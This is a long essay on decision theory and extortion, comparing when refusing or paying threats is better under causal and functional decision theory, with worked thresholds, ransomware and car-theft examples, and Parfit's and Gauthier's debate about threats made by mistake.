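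When such a game has a fixed number of rounds, Shavell and Spier find that the threatener does the harm and the target pays nothing. In the last round, the threatener will do the harm whether or not he has been paid, so the target keeps its money. In the round before that, he has no later payment to wait for, so he might as well do the harm then, and the target again has no reason to pay. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A threatener who can go on collecting indefinitely has a reason not to burn the shop, because he would lose his income.

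Enjoying the harm doesn't always make a threatener unresponsive. An arsonist might value a fire at $1,000 and be able to collect $5,000 from any shopkeeper who pays. If he has time to visit every shop, he will threaten them all, since he gains something even from those who refuse. If he can visit only one, he will look for someone who will pay, and a reputation for refusing will protect a shopkeeper from him. An arsonist who values the fire at $10,000 would rather visit someone who will refuse, or take the money from someone who pays and then burn the shop anyway.

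### Threateners who don't check

A threatener who doesn't enjoy causing harm and can predict how targets will respond may still threaten everyone, because checking each target costs too much. Computer scientist Cormac Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* analyzes the economics of this for online crime. It contrasts scalable attacks, which cost almost the same however many users they reach, with targeted attacks, which take effort for each user. In a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley said that with scalable costs, "you attack everyone as often as possible."

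Checking whether a target would refuse is worthwhile only if it costs less than the share of refusers multiplied by the cost of making a threat. Suppose a criminal spends one cent to send a demand to a household and $1 to find out whether that household would pay. If 99 households in 100 refuse, checking all 100 costs $100 and saves 99 cents. A kidnapping gang, by contrast, might spend $50,000 on each abduction. If half of all families refuse to pay, checking saves the gang an average of $25,000 per family, so it is worthwhile at any cost below that.

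Few criminals can ignore their costs completely. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who target internet users have to make a profit on average, so they need either scalable costs or an efficient way to find suitable victims. Many attacks take little effort at first but much more later, when somebody has to answer victims' messages or move the money. An attacker may therefore send the first message to everyone and choose more carefully whom to spend time on.

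A threatener can be choosy about her targets, however, without responding to whether they refuse. Herley's targeted attacker looks for users who are visibly worth much more than average. If she checks how rich a company is but not whether it pays, she will leave poor companies alone and may still threaten rich ones that refuse to pay.

### One target and many

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* said that ignoring extortion is the winning move unless the extortioner acts regardless of the probability of success. Another commenter suggested that many real extortioners do, including ransomware gangs, because they can't find out in advance how likely a particular victim is to pay. Someone answered that extorting regardless is a good strategy only if the probability of success is fairly high, and that in a population that mostly refuses, such an extortioner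 would start a war and lose it. In the final comment of the exchange, someone replied that an unconditional refuser would fare just as badly among unconditional extortioners.

The disagreement largely disappears once one specifies whose refusal the extortioner is ignoring. Imagine a gang that spends $2 million a year sending a demand for $1,000 to each of a country's 100,000 firms. It breaks even if 2% of them pay. Currently 5% pay, so it collects $5 million, for a profit of $3 million. If one firm switches from paying to refusing, the gang loses $1,000 and sends that firm the same demand the next year, so its responsiveness to the firm is 0. But if the share of firms that pay fell to 1%, the gang would lose $1 million a year and stop, so its responsiveness to the country is 1.

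A manager deciding for one firm and a minister deciding for all of them could therefore rightly reach opposite conclusions about the same gang. The manager's refusal would bring on the harm and prevent nothing, unless the gang was barely breaking even. The minister's policy of refusal could end the demands if firms followed it.

A manager who follows FDT would also take into account the other firms whose decisions depend on the same procedure as hers. If 4,000 of the 5,000 paying firms reasoned exactly as she does, they would all refuse when she did, and the gang would go out of business. DiGiovanni's doubts apply here too, since even agents who accept the same decision theory may model the problem differently or pay attention to different evidence. Few managers could say how many others share their procedure.

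An adversary responds to a group's refusal only if it needs the money. The ownerless program would keep sending demands even if everyone in a country refused, and so would the arsonist who likes fires enough to set them without being paid. Both are unresponsive to individuals and groups alike, whereas gangs that don't check individual targets are unresponsive only to individuals. Such a gang responds to groups it can easily tell apart from others. If it can see what country a firm is in but not what industry, an agreement among a country's hospitals to refuse will do little for them as long as the country's other firms keep paying.

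Car theft offers some evidence that criminals can respond to a group while ignoring the individuals in it. Lojack is a hidden device that helps police recover stolen cars. Thieves can't see which cars have it, so installing it doesn't make the owner's car any less likely to be stolen. Yet *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of a study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston and 35% in Newark after Lojack arrived. Other crimes didn't change much, which makes a general fall in crime a less likely explanation. Ayres and Levitt estimated that the people who bought the device received less than a tenth of its total benefit.

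Gonzalez Navarro argues that other car owners benefit only because thieves don't know which cars carry the device. If thieves could tell, they would have reason to avoid those cars and steal others. A firm that refuses ransoms is in a similar position. As long as gangs can't tell which firms refuse to pay, its refusal mainly protects other firms, by making firms in general slightly less profitable to attack. If gangs could easily look up each firm's record, its refusal would protect the firm itself and might lead gangs to attack other firms instead.

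## The share of unresponsive threateners at which refusal starts to lose

A company that receives a ransom demand usually can't tell what kind of adversary sent it, so the value of refusing depends on the proportion of each kind. Simple algebra gives the proportions at which refusing starts to cost more than paying.

### The threshold

Suppose a target with a reputation for paying would receive threats from *a* responsive threateners, *b* unconditional committers and *w* payment-proof attackers. Each demands that the target pay *c* and threatens it with a loss of *h*. The responsive threateners know the target's policy and leave refusers alone, while the others threaten payers and refusers alike. The target can't tell the three types apart, so it has to give them all the same answer.

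If the target pays, it gives *c* to every adversary and still suffers the harm from the payment-proof attackers. It loses

(a + b + w)c + wh.

If it refuses, it never hears from the responsive threateners, but all the others do the harm. It loses

(b + w)h.

Both totals include *wh*, which therefore cancels out of the comparison. Refusing is cheaper if *bh* is less than (a + b + w)c, or equivalently if

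b / (a + b + w) < c / h.

The left side is the share of unconditional committers among all adversaries who would threaten a payer, and the right side is the payment as a fraction of the harm. A target that refuses saves one payment for every adversary who would have threatened a payer, but suffers one extra harm for every unconditional committer.

With a payment of $100,000 and a harm of $500,000, the threshold is 20%. The table gives the losses for four groups of 100 adversaries.

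| Responsive | Unconditional | Payment-proof | Unconditional share | Loss from paying | Loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | $15m | $20m |
| 75 | 15 | 10 | 15% | $15m | $12.5m |
| 60 | 15 | 25 | 15% | $22.5m | $20m |
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% | $55m | $50m |

In the top row, refusing prevents 60 of 100 threats but costs $5 million more than paying. The target avoids 100 payments but suffers 30 extra harms, each as bad as five payments. If 15 of those 30 unconditional committers were responsive instead, as in the next row, refusing would cost $2.5 million less than paying.

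Payment-proof attackers make refusing more attractive, even though refusing does nothing to stop them. The third row is the same as the top row except that 15 unconditional committers have become payment-proof. A refuser still loses $20 million, because those 15 attackers would harm it in either case. But a payer loses $22.5 million instead of $15 million, because they take its money and then do the harm. In the bottom row, none of the adversaries is responsive, so refusing deters nobody, but it is still cheaper than paying because nine out of ten payments would achieve nothing.

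The same reasoning applies to threateners who sometimes break their word. If the 30 unconditional committers in the top row harmed 40% of those who paid them, they would be equivalent to 18 reliable ones and 12 payment-proof attackers. The unconditional share would fall to 18%, and refusing would become slightly cheaper, at $20 million against $21 million. A target therefore needs to know both how often threateners keep their promises and how many of them it could have deterred.

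### Small demands and large ones

In the Mechanical Blackmail, the target can pay $1,000 to avoid a loss of $1,000,000, so the threshold is one in a thousand. If 999 out of 1,000 blackmailers are responsive and one is an unconditional committer, both policies cost $1 million in total. With two unconditional committers, refusing costs $2 million and paying still costs $1 million. Refusing is the better policy only if the target is more than 99.9% confident that the blackmailer would have held back from a target who refuses. The original story stipulates this, but few real targets could be that confident.

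The threshold is much higher in Counterfactual Blackmail, a similar problem with different sums that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes. The target is an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once the researcher releases the virus, it will stop only if the AI pays $100 million within a day. If the harm is exactly $150 million, the threshold is two-thirds, so refusing would remain the better policy even if 60% of such researchers were unconditional committers.

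In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz thinks someone should obviously pay $1 to a blackmailer who could otherwise ruin him, and calls FDT's advice to refuse "insane". A commenter replied that an FDT agent would pay if the demand was small enough and some blackmailers made their threats unconditionally. The commenter compared demands of $1 and $99,000, each backed by a harm of $100,000. By the formula above, an FDT agent would pay the $1 if more than 0.001% of blackmailers were unconditional committers, but would pay the $99,000 only if more than 99% were.

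Schwarz accepted that FDT might recommend paying the $1, but pointed out that it would still recommend refusing if the blackmailer was reliable enough. He is right, and anyone who finds refusal absurd in that case still has an objection to FDT. But the blackmailer would have to be extraordinarily reliable, and people who imagine the case may be picturing an ordinary blackmailer, whom FDT would recommend paying.

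### Threateners who guess wrong

Responsive threateners who misjudge their targets also threaten some refusers. If every threatener is responsive but misjudges payers and refusers alike with probability *e*, a payer loses (1 − e)c on average and a refuser loses *eh*, so refusing is cheaper only if

e / (1 − e) < c / h.

If the payment is $100,000 and the harm is $500,000, refusing loses less than paying only when the threatener is right more than five times in six about whether a target would pay. If the threatener is right 80% of the time, a payer would lose $80,000 on average and a refuser $100,000.

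Yudkowsky and Soares consider a slightly different error in the Mechanical Blackmail. Their blackmailer threatens every payer, but also threatens 0.09% of refusers by mistake. An FDT agent refuses, because refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. They write that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but this must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110. The agent should switch to paying when the rate passes 0.1%, which is also the threshold for unconditional committers. The two thresholds match because a refuser loses as much on average to a blackmailer who wrongly threatens one refuser in a thousand as to a population in which one blackmailer in a thousand threatens everyone.

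The next table gives both limits for the cases so far. The limit on errors assumes that the threatener is equally likely to misjudge payers and refusers.

| Payment | Harm | Refusing loses if the unconditional share is above | Refusing loses if the error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $100,000 | $500,000 | 20% | 16.7% |
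| $100m | $150m | 66.7% | 40% |
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 99% | 49.7% |

The effects of errors and unconditional committers add up, so a target can be well below both limits and still do better to pay. With 75 responsive threateners, 15 unconditional committers and 10 payment-proof attackers, refusing was $2.5 million cheaper without errors. If the responsive threateners misjudge one target in ten, a refuser receives 7.5 more threats on average and its loss rises to $16.25 million, while a payer receives 7.5 fewer and loses $14.25 million. Refusing becomes more expensive than paying once the error rate passes about 5.6%.

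When there are no payment-proof attackers, refusing is the better policy if the chance that a refuser receives a threat, divided by the chance that a payer does, is below *c/h*. For the company in the previous section, those chances were 10% and 30%, so the ratio was a third, which is above its *c/h* of a fifth. Refusing would have been better only if it had cut the chance of a threat to below 6%.

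### Why "refuse all threats" isn't FDT's advice

FDT's advice on threats depends on whom the target expects to face, though its admirers sometimes sum it up as never giving in. With the mix of threateners in the top row of the first table, an FDT agent expects to lose $15 million by paying and $20 million by refusing, so it pays. It refuses with the mix in the second row.

DiGiovanni makes a related point about bargaining, arguing that whether one way of bargaining is more effective than another depends on whom the bargainer will meet. Two targets who both follow FDT could therefore answer the same threatener differently if they expect different mixes of adversaries.

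Advocates of logical decision theories illustrate this dependence with a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. If the rock is the only opponent an agent will ever face, the agent should defect, because the rock's move is fixed. In a second version, one opponent in ten is such a rock, and the other nine cooperate only with agents who would cooperate both with them and with the rock.

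With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3. An agent that cooperates with everyone, including the rocks, averages 2. An agent that defects against rocks gets 3 from them but can get only 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.2. The agent should therefore cooperate with the rocks, even though their move doesn't depend on what it does. If more than half of its opponents were rocks, it would do better to defect against them.

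An unconditional committer is like the rock in that its commitment doesn't depend on the target's policy. In the model above, the target can't tell unconditional committers from responsive threateners, so a policy of paying the former means paying the latter too. In the rock example, the agent knows it is facing a rock, but the other opponents care how it treats rocks. A target that could recognize unconditional committers might likewise have reason to refuse them if paying them would encourage imitators.

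### Before and after the threat arrives

The share in the formula describes the adversaries who would threaten a payer, and a target can estimate it before receiving any threat. Once a threat has arrived, the odds of who sent it may be quite different. In the earlier group of 75 responsive threateners, 15 unconditional committers and 10 payment-proof attackers, all 100 would threaten a payer. A payer who receives a threat therefore learns nothing about who sent it, and the chance that it came from an unconditional committer is still 15%.

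A refuser receives threats only from the 25 adversaries it can't deter, none of whom are responsive threateners. Any threat it receives has a 15 in 25, or 60%, chance of coming from an unconditional committer. Once it has been threatened, refusing will certainly cost it $500,000. Paying would cost $100,000 and leave a 40% chance of suffering the $500,000 harm anyway, for an expected loss of $300,000.

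A CDT agent pays, because paying is now $200,000 cheaper. An updateless agent agrees about the odds but refuses. Refusing 25 threats costs it an extra $200,000 each, or $5 million, but deters 75 responsive threateners who would have taken $100,000 each, or $7.5 million. The $2.5 million difference is the advantage of refusing shown in the first table.

CDT has a threshold as well. After a threat has arrived, it recommends paying if

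(a + b) / (a + b + w) > c / h,

with the numbers taken from the adversaries who would have threatened this particular target. For a payer, the left side is the share of threats that a payment would call off, whether they came from responsive threateners or unconditional committers. In effect, a CDT agent treats them all as unconditional committers, since all of them have already committed themselves.

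CDT and FDT therefore disagree about whether to pay only when *c/h* lies between the two shares. For the 75, 15 and 10 adversaries, the unconditional share is 15% and the share that a payment would call off is 90%, so if *c/h* is 20%, CDT pays and FDT refuses. At the same *c/h*, both pay when the numbers are 60, 30 and 10, and both refuse when they are 5, 10 and 85, because only 15% of payments would then prevent any harm.

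CDT and FDT agree about which agent to build in advance. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT recommends building an agent that refuses Counterfactual Blackmail. If more than two-thirds of the blackmailing researchers were committed to making the threat however the agent would respond, both theories would recommend building an agent that pays.

Choosing a policy in advance helps only if the target's estimate of the mix is reasonable. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* acknowledges that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that just wants the highest expected value according to its prior, the beliefs it starts with. But the prior may be wrong. If a target is certain that only 5% of its adversaries are unconditional committers when the real figure is 30%, it will refuse and lose $20 million when it could have lost $15 million. Later threats won't correct the estimate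 if the prior left no room for a higher figure.

A target may never have thought of unconditional committers. *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes that when an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had missed, it should revise its prior and then reconsider its commitments under the new prior. A company that had assumed all gangs were responsive could change its policy after learning that some threaten everyone. This seems sensible, but it also gives gangs a reason to persuade the company that it has overlooked something.

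### When paying is a weakness

Giving in because the threat has already arrived is a weakness when most threateners made their threats because they expected the target to give in. In the 75, 15 and 10 group, a CDT agent that hasn't committed in advance loses $2.5 million more than a refuser. It would pay nearly that much beforehand for a contract binding it to refuse.

Such an agent may also attract adversaries who would otherwise have left it alone. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* argues that if a causal decision theorist will voluntarily lose money to someone in a certain situation, people have a strong incentive to put him in that situation. In the paper's example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't take. Because he can't take both, at least one box must contain $3. A CDT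 buyer treats her prediction as fixed, so he must think at least one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of containing the money. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it. If she predicts well enough, he usually finds it empty.

A CDT agent can't always sign a binding contract in time to protect itself. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem uses the same dollar amounts as Counterfactual Blackmail, but the researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code when the agent gets a chance to modify itself, and will use that copy to predict whether the agent will modify itself to refuse. A CDT agent sees no benefit in the modification, because nothing it does now can affect the copy. It expects the threat either way, and refusing would then cost $150 million, while paying would cost $100 million. Depending on how one models the case, it might even pay $49 million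 to avoid the modification. An FDT agent would modify itself, because it expects the researcher to find the same decision in the copy.

Paying is prudent when the unconditional share is above *c/h*. In the 60, 30 and 10 group, the contract that a CDT agent wanted in the other case would cost it $5 million, so a CDT agent and an FDT agent would both turn it down. This might make them easier targets, but the extra payments to responsive threateners would cost less than the harm the agents avoid by paying.

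The unconditional share also depends on who is deciding. When criminals send everyone the same demand, a single household should count them under *b*, unless its decision is linked to those of many others. A government setting a policy for every household should count them under *a*.

### Assumptions behind the threshold

The formula treats the number of each kind of adversary as fixed, but responsive threateners may give up if enough targets refuse, and some may imitate unconditional committers if targets pay those committers. Paying when 30% of threateners are unconditional may therefore be the right choice this year but a mistake in the long run, if the payments attract new threateners.

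The formula also assumes a fixed demand, but a threatener can usually choose how much to ask for. With a harm of $500,000 and an unconditional share of 15%, a target that applied the formula to each demand would refuse $100,000 but pay anything below $75,000. A responsive threatener who knew this would ask for $74,000. The target could respond by refusing smaller demands as well, or by paying only some of the time, so that the threatener gained nothing by changing the demand.

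Payments may also recur. If a gang that has collected $100,000 comes back twice for the same amount, and the target pays each time, paying costs $300,000 in total. The threshold rises from 20% to 60%, and refusing becomes the better policy for all four groups in the first table. But a small company that couldn't survive losing $500,000 should count that harm as worse than five payments of $100,000, which lowers the threshold.

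Finally, whether a threatener spares a refuser may depend on what other targets would conclude. In the discussion of *Blackmail, continued*, one participant suggests that a blackmailer might hesitate to spare principled refusers in case other targets decided that they could refuse too. Sparing the refusers is safe only if those other targets can see how they themselves differ from the refusers. Another participant doubts that real threateners are this sophisticated, and compares an ordinary American prosecutor to a simple computer script. Such a prosecutor threatens a defendant with many charges, then seeks a reasonable conviction if he pleads guilty and the harshest possible outcome if he doesn't, whatever he has signaled about his policy. Both participants give reasons for a refuser to expect more threats than its reputation would suggest, so a target that estimates the unconditional share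 by asking who would want to threaten a known refuser may underestimate it.

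## Whether to pay when a threat has been made by mistake

Even a well-chosen refusal policy sometimes fails to prevent a threat. A responsive threatener may misjudge the target, forget whom she is dealing with or set off her own program by accident. The target can still avoid the harm by paying, but then he breaks the policy that has protected him until now. Philosophers were arguing about what he should do as early as the 1980s, long before anyone proposed FDT.

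### Your Fatal Threat

The argument began with promises, when the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that it is rational to keep agreements even when breaking them would be advantageous. He argued that people can often tell who would cheat and will leave them out of useful agreements, so it is to a person's advantage to be trustworthy. He concluded that it is rational to act as a trustworthy person would. His general principle was that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is advantageous to have.

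In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit tests this principle on threats. In the case he calls Your Fatal Threat, two people share a desert island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller" and makes the other her slave by regularly threatening to explode a bomb that would kill them both. He can regain his freedom only by becoming a "threat-ignorer". He does, and she no longer has a reason to threaten him, because she can see that he would ignore her even if it meant they both died. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut, and she will do it if he ignores her.

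Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer, but that it would be irrational for him to ignore this threat. Gauthier at first disagreed, then revised his principle. Parfit considers three versions:

- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better.
- (B) It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life go better.
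- (C) It is rational to act on a disposition if one has reason to believe that having it is making one's life go better now.

Under (A), the man should keep the coconut and die, because he had good reason to become a threat-ignorer. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion.

Under version (B), the man may hand over the coconut, because once he hears the threat he no longer has reason to believe that his disposition has made his life go better. But Parfit then supposes that the man would have died some time ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. The disposition has then given him a longer life even if it kills him today, so under (B) he should keep the coconut. Parfit sees no reason why anyone should die for a disposition merely because it once saved his life.

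Parfit has a rescue party land on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. This addresses the objection someone might raise that death is no great loss to a man who would otherwise go back to being a slave. It would now be irrational for him to keep his disposition if he could lose it. Parfit argues that Gauthier has to agree, since it is advantageous to be someone who loses dispositions when they become disastrous. If it is irrational to keep the disposition, it is hard to see why it would be rational to die by acting on it.

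Version (C) gives a sensible answer in all of these cases, because the disposition no longer benefits the man. But it ruins Gauthier's argument about promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but often stops helping once they have to keep it. Someone who could break a promise secretly would do best to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it.

Version (C) also implies that some strange behavior is rational. In what Parfit calls Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now useless. Before the robber leaves, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them gains him nothing, since the drug has already convinced the robber. But being insane is to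 the man's advantage at that moment, so the burning is rational under (C).

Instead of revising his principle, Gauthier could have tried adding an exception to the disposition, so that a man would ignore threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. According to Parfit, Gauthier replied that any such qualification might have made the disposition less valuable beforehand. This is plainly true of an exception for disasters, because every threat to blow up the island is disastrous to ignore, and a man with that exception would still be a slave. An exception for genuine lapses is much narrower, and might make the disposition only slightly less valuable.

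Gauthier also argued from nuclear deterrence that if it is rational for a country to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate when deterrence fails. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that the intention could be rational but denied that retaliation would be. Gauthier answered that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replied that a policy of this sort doesn't require the acts, because the intention or disposition brings the benefit and the harmful acts that come with it are "merely the unwelcome side-effects."

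### Paying $1 to avoid ruin

*On Functional Decision Theory* uses the $1 demand discussed earlier as a case against FDT. Under FDT, the target should refuse, but Schwarz thinks he should pay. The case has the same structure as Your Fatal Threat, with a blackmailer's false prediction in place of the lapse. Schwarz adds two conditions that rule out easy replies. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a follower of FDT could face this demand. The target is also certain that he will never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage future blackmailers.

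Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises. But he questions whether FDT agents do better, as their defenders say, because this depends on how one measures success. Suppose paying costs $1, ruin costs $100,000, and the blackmailer threatens every payer and, by mistake, one refuser in a million. Across all agents, payers lose $1 each and refusers lose an average of 10 cents, so FDT does better. Among only those who are threatened, payers lose $1 each and refusers lose $100,000 each, so CDT does better. Schwarz prefers to compare results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, though he admits he can't prove this is the right test either.

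How well an FDT agent does also depends on its environment, as in Schwarz's earlier case of someone who punishes FDT agents. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* jokingly makes the same point, warning that academic philosophers will think a convert to FDT silly, which will make the convert sad. Schwarz's other example is a man who wonders whether to have children, knowing they would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having them. He then leads a worse life than a CDT agent would in his place.

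Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every problem. They claim only that FDT appears to do best in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends on how it behaves in the dilemma, not on which theory it follows. They concede that nobody has yet defined this kind of fairness precisely. Schwarz objects that a defender of CDT could call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control. The same defender could call the blackmail unfair because the threat has already arrived.

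If a malfunction starts a blackmailer's program equally often for everyone, whatever decision theory they follow, FDT's defenders can't dismiss the case as unfair and have to say what the target should do.

### When the target knows it was a fault

An FDT agent who gets a letter in the Mechanical Blackmail problem refuses to pay, even though it knows the blackmailer predicted wrongly. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who refuses. This resembles Gauthier's view, and Schwarz complains that they never mention him. But Gauthier infers that an act is rational from the value of the disposition behind it, while an FDT agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output.

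In Schelling's Case, the drug convinces the robber that threats won't work, and he would leave whether or not the man burned his manuscripts. An FDT agent would therefore see no benefit in burning them, although a man made irrational by the drug wouldn't be following FDT. The blackmailer, by contrast, predicts whether the target will refuse. If she predicts accurately, the target can't pay and still get the benefit of being a refuser. Parfit's description of such acts as side-effects therefore fits the robbery better than the blackmail.

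But a threat caused by a fault doesn't depend on the target's decision. Suppose a power surge sometimes starts the blackmailer's program without her, and this happens to one person in 10,000, whether payer or refuser. Otherwise, she threatens every payer and no refusers. A payer loses $1,000 and a refuser loses an average of $100, so refusing is the better policy.

A refuser who receives a letter can be certain that a surge started the program, because the blackmailer never threatens refusers on purpose. Nothing he could have resolved to do would have prevented this. Paying would save him $999,000, so why shouldn't he pay?

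FDT's answer is that he can be certain the threat was a mistake only because he refuses to pay. If he were someone who would conclude that it was a mistake and then pay, the blackmailer would have predicted this and threatened him on purpose, so his conclusion would be wrong. This is a good reason not to adopt a policy of paying in such cases. Parfit and Schwarz could still reply that the surge has already happened, and that paying now won't cause the blackmailer to have threatened him on purpose.

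The answer changes if the target can tell which letters were sent by mistake. Suppose the program adds an error code to letters triggered by a surge, and the blackmailer can't forge it. The target can then adopt a policy of refusing ordinary letters and paying when he sees the code. Paying for coded letters costs an average of 10 cents, while refusing them costs $100 and deters nobody. An FDT agent would therefore pay, as Parfit and Schwarz would advise. If the blackmailer could forge the code, she would put it on all her letters, and the agent would have to ignore it.

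Soares and Fallenstein note that an agent that selects policies can always copy an agent that just responds to its latest observation, but the reverse isn't true. In the surge example, a policy can treat ordinary and coded letters differently, so an FDT agent doesn't have to refuse both to be consistent.

Your Fatal Threat may resemble the coded letter more than the ordinary one. Because the man and woman are transparent to each other, he may be able to see that her lapse is genuine, and she can't fake one. If so, he could have adopted a policy of ignoring all threats except those made in a genuine lapse, as long as this didn't give her a way to cause lapses deliberately. An FDT agent with that policy would hand over the coconut.

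The rescue party makes an exception even easier to justify, because the woman could exploit it only until the boat left. The man could also limit it to trifles like a coconut, so that she couldn't make him send the rescuers away. Parfit rules out such exceptions by allowing us to assume that no qualified disposition would have been as good for the man. Under that assumption, FDT would probably require him to refuse and die even after the rescuers had landed, and Parfit's objection to Gauthier applies to FDT as well.

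An online commenter called dxu defended refusal differently in reply to Schwarz, arguing that the person facing blackmail may be a hypothetical version of the target, whom the blackmailer is imagining to predict what the real one will do. According to dxu, someone who refuses is very likely to be hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. The defense is particularly weak when the target can tell that a fault caused the threat. A power surge involves no prediction, so the target has no reason to suspect that he exists only in a prediction.

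### Keeping faith with one's past self

Schmied's recent essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* defends the same refusals without insisting that they are rational. Schmied starts from the fact that everyone would like to have committed to refusing before a predictor decides whether to threaten them. He proposes making one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Someone who later refuses a threat is then cooperating with his past self. Schmied says this gives the same recommendations as FDT in practice, though he thinks the reframing fails as a substitute for the metaphysical questions.

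Schmied's main example is a variant of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times leaves two transparent boxes. The right box always contains a glitter bomb, which would take hours to clean up. The left box contains a deadly bomb only if the predictor expected the person to choose the right box on seeing the deadly bomb. The person sees the deadly bomb. In Schmied's telling, the person weeps, reaches for the glitter, finds that he can't betray his past self, takes the left box and burns to death.

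This makes it easier to imagine somebody refusing when refusal is fatal. People do sometimes get out of bed early because they resolved to the night before. But Parfit had already objected to Gauthier's example of someone who carries out a disastrous threat after deterrence has failed, asking, "why should she remain faithful now?" Loyalty may explain her behavior, but it isn't clear that it gives her a reason to carry out the threat when doing so will achieve nothing.

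The great commitment gives the same answers as FDT in the power surge case. The target's past self would have wanted him to pay if he saw the error code, so paying would keep the commitment. If the fault left no sign, his past self would have wanted him to refuse, and he would lose $1,000,000.

Several readers told Schmied that they wouldn't go that far. One would pay a few hundred dollars to honor a past self's wishes but wouldn't burn to death. Another thought that his present self, who wasn't facing any boxes, would commit to not dying. Such people refuse only up to a point. If threateners can see where that point is, they can demand the same money and threaten something worse.

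Other readers thought the essay conceded too much. Commenting on the LessWrong version, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, objected to giving up the word "rational" before ruling out a theory on which people should always do what is rational. A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Eliezer, presumably Yudkowsky, objected that a CDT agent who made the great commitment wouldn't become an FDT agent. It would protect itself in future dilemmas but still follow CDT where somebody had already predicted it. Schmied replied that hardly anyone has been predicting people closely enough for this to matter.

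### The pragmatic version

Another proposal, pragmatic FDT, also allows that refusing can be the right choice, but is meant to avoid reasoning about logically impossible worlds. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for evidence that something, such as a blackmailer's prediction, matches its own decision process, using ordinary methods like testing a predictor's record in randomized trials. If it finds a likely match, it estimates the probability that the match is real and looks for the policy with the best expected result. It adopts that policy if the result is better than that of CDT's recommendation, and otherwise follows CDT.

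In the Mechanical Blackmail problem, this agent refuses to pay only if *p* is above 99.9%, the same threshold as before. When it sees an error code from a power surge, it finds no correlation between its decision and the surge, so it follows CDT and pays.

An unmarked fault is harder, because the answer depends on when the agent estimates *p*. Beforehand, it might estimate 99.99% and decide to refuse. Once it receives a letter, it knows the connection has failed in this case. If it then lowers *p* to almost zero, it will pay, and a good predictor would have foreseen this and threatened it on purpose. To stay protected, the agent has to keep its earlier estimate and accept the loss.

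Supporters of the pragmatic version accept this loss because the policy does well in almost every other case. They compare it to games, where a good strategy often gives up something in one branch to gain in others. This describes the trade fairly, but it doesn't explain why someone already in the bad branch should accept the loss. The proposal's demand for evidence is more useful. An agent that has to check whether a threatener is really tracking the agent's decisions is less likely to die over a coconut when the threatener has visibly forgotten what the agent would do.

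### The disposition, the act and the design

Much of this dispute conflates three questions: which disposition a person should acquire, which act is rational once a threat has arrived, and what a designer should build. *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* similarly distinguishes theories of the best actions, policies and agents. In a comment on Schmied's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says that CDT and FDT are both right but answer different questions, CDT about which act is rational and FDT about which decision algorithm is. He says Newcomb problems show that the best algorithm doesn't always produce the best act.

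Few dispute that it is rational to become disposed to refuse threats when refusal deters threateners and they rarely make mistakes. Parfit stresses that an ordinary self-interested person has as much reason as Gauthier does to become a refuser. He denies only that this makes every resulting act rational.

Whether the act is rational remains disputed. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it goes against one's current preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anybody would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if a different theory were correct. But a parent might be equally glad to hear that she had taken the drug in Schelling's Case, without thinking it rational to burn manuscripts. Parfit also imagines a demon who rewards people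 for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, a belief that would be useful but false.

Parfit's argument shows that the usefulness of refusing isn't enough to make it rational after a mistake. It doesn't show that refusing is irrational, because FDT's defenders can say that a rational agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, not a single act. It doesn't help them to say that a committed refuser can't do otherwise. Parfit allows that a strong disposition may excuse someone from certain kinds of criticism, but he denies that it makes the act rational.

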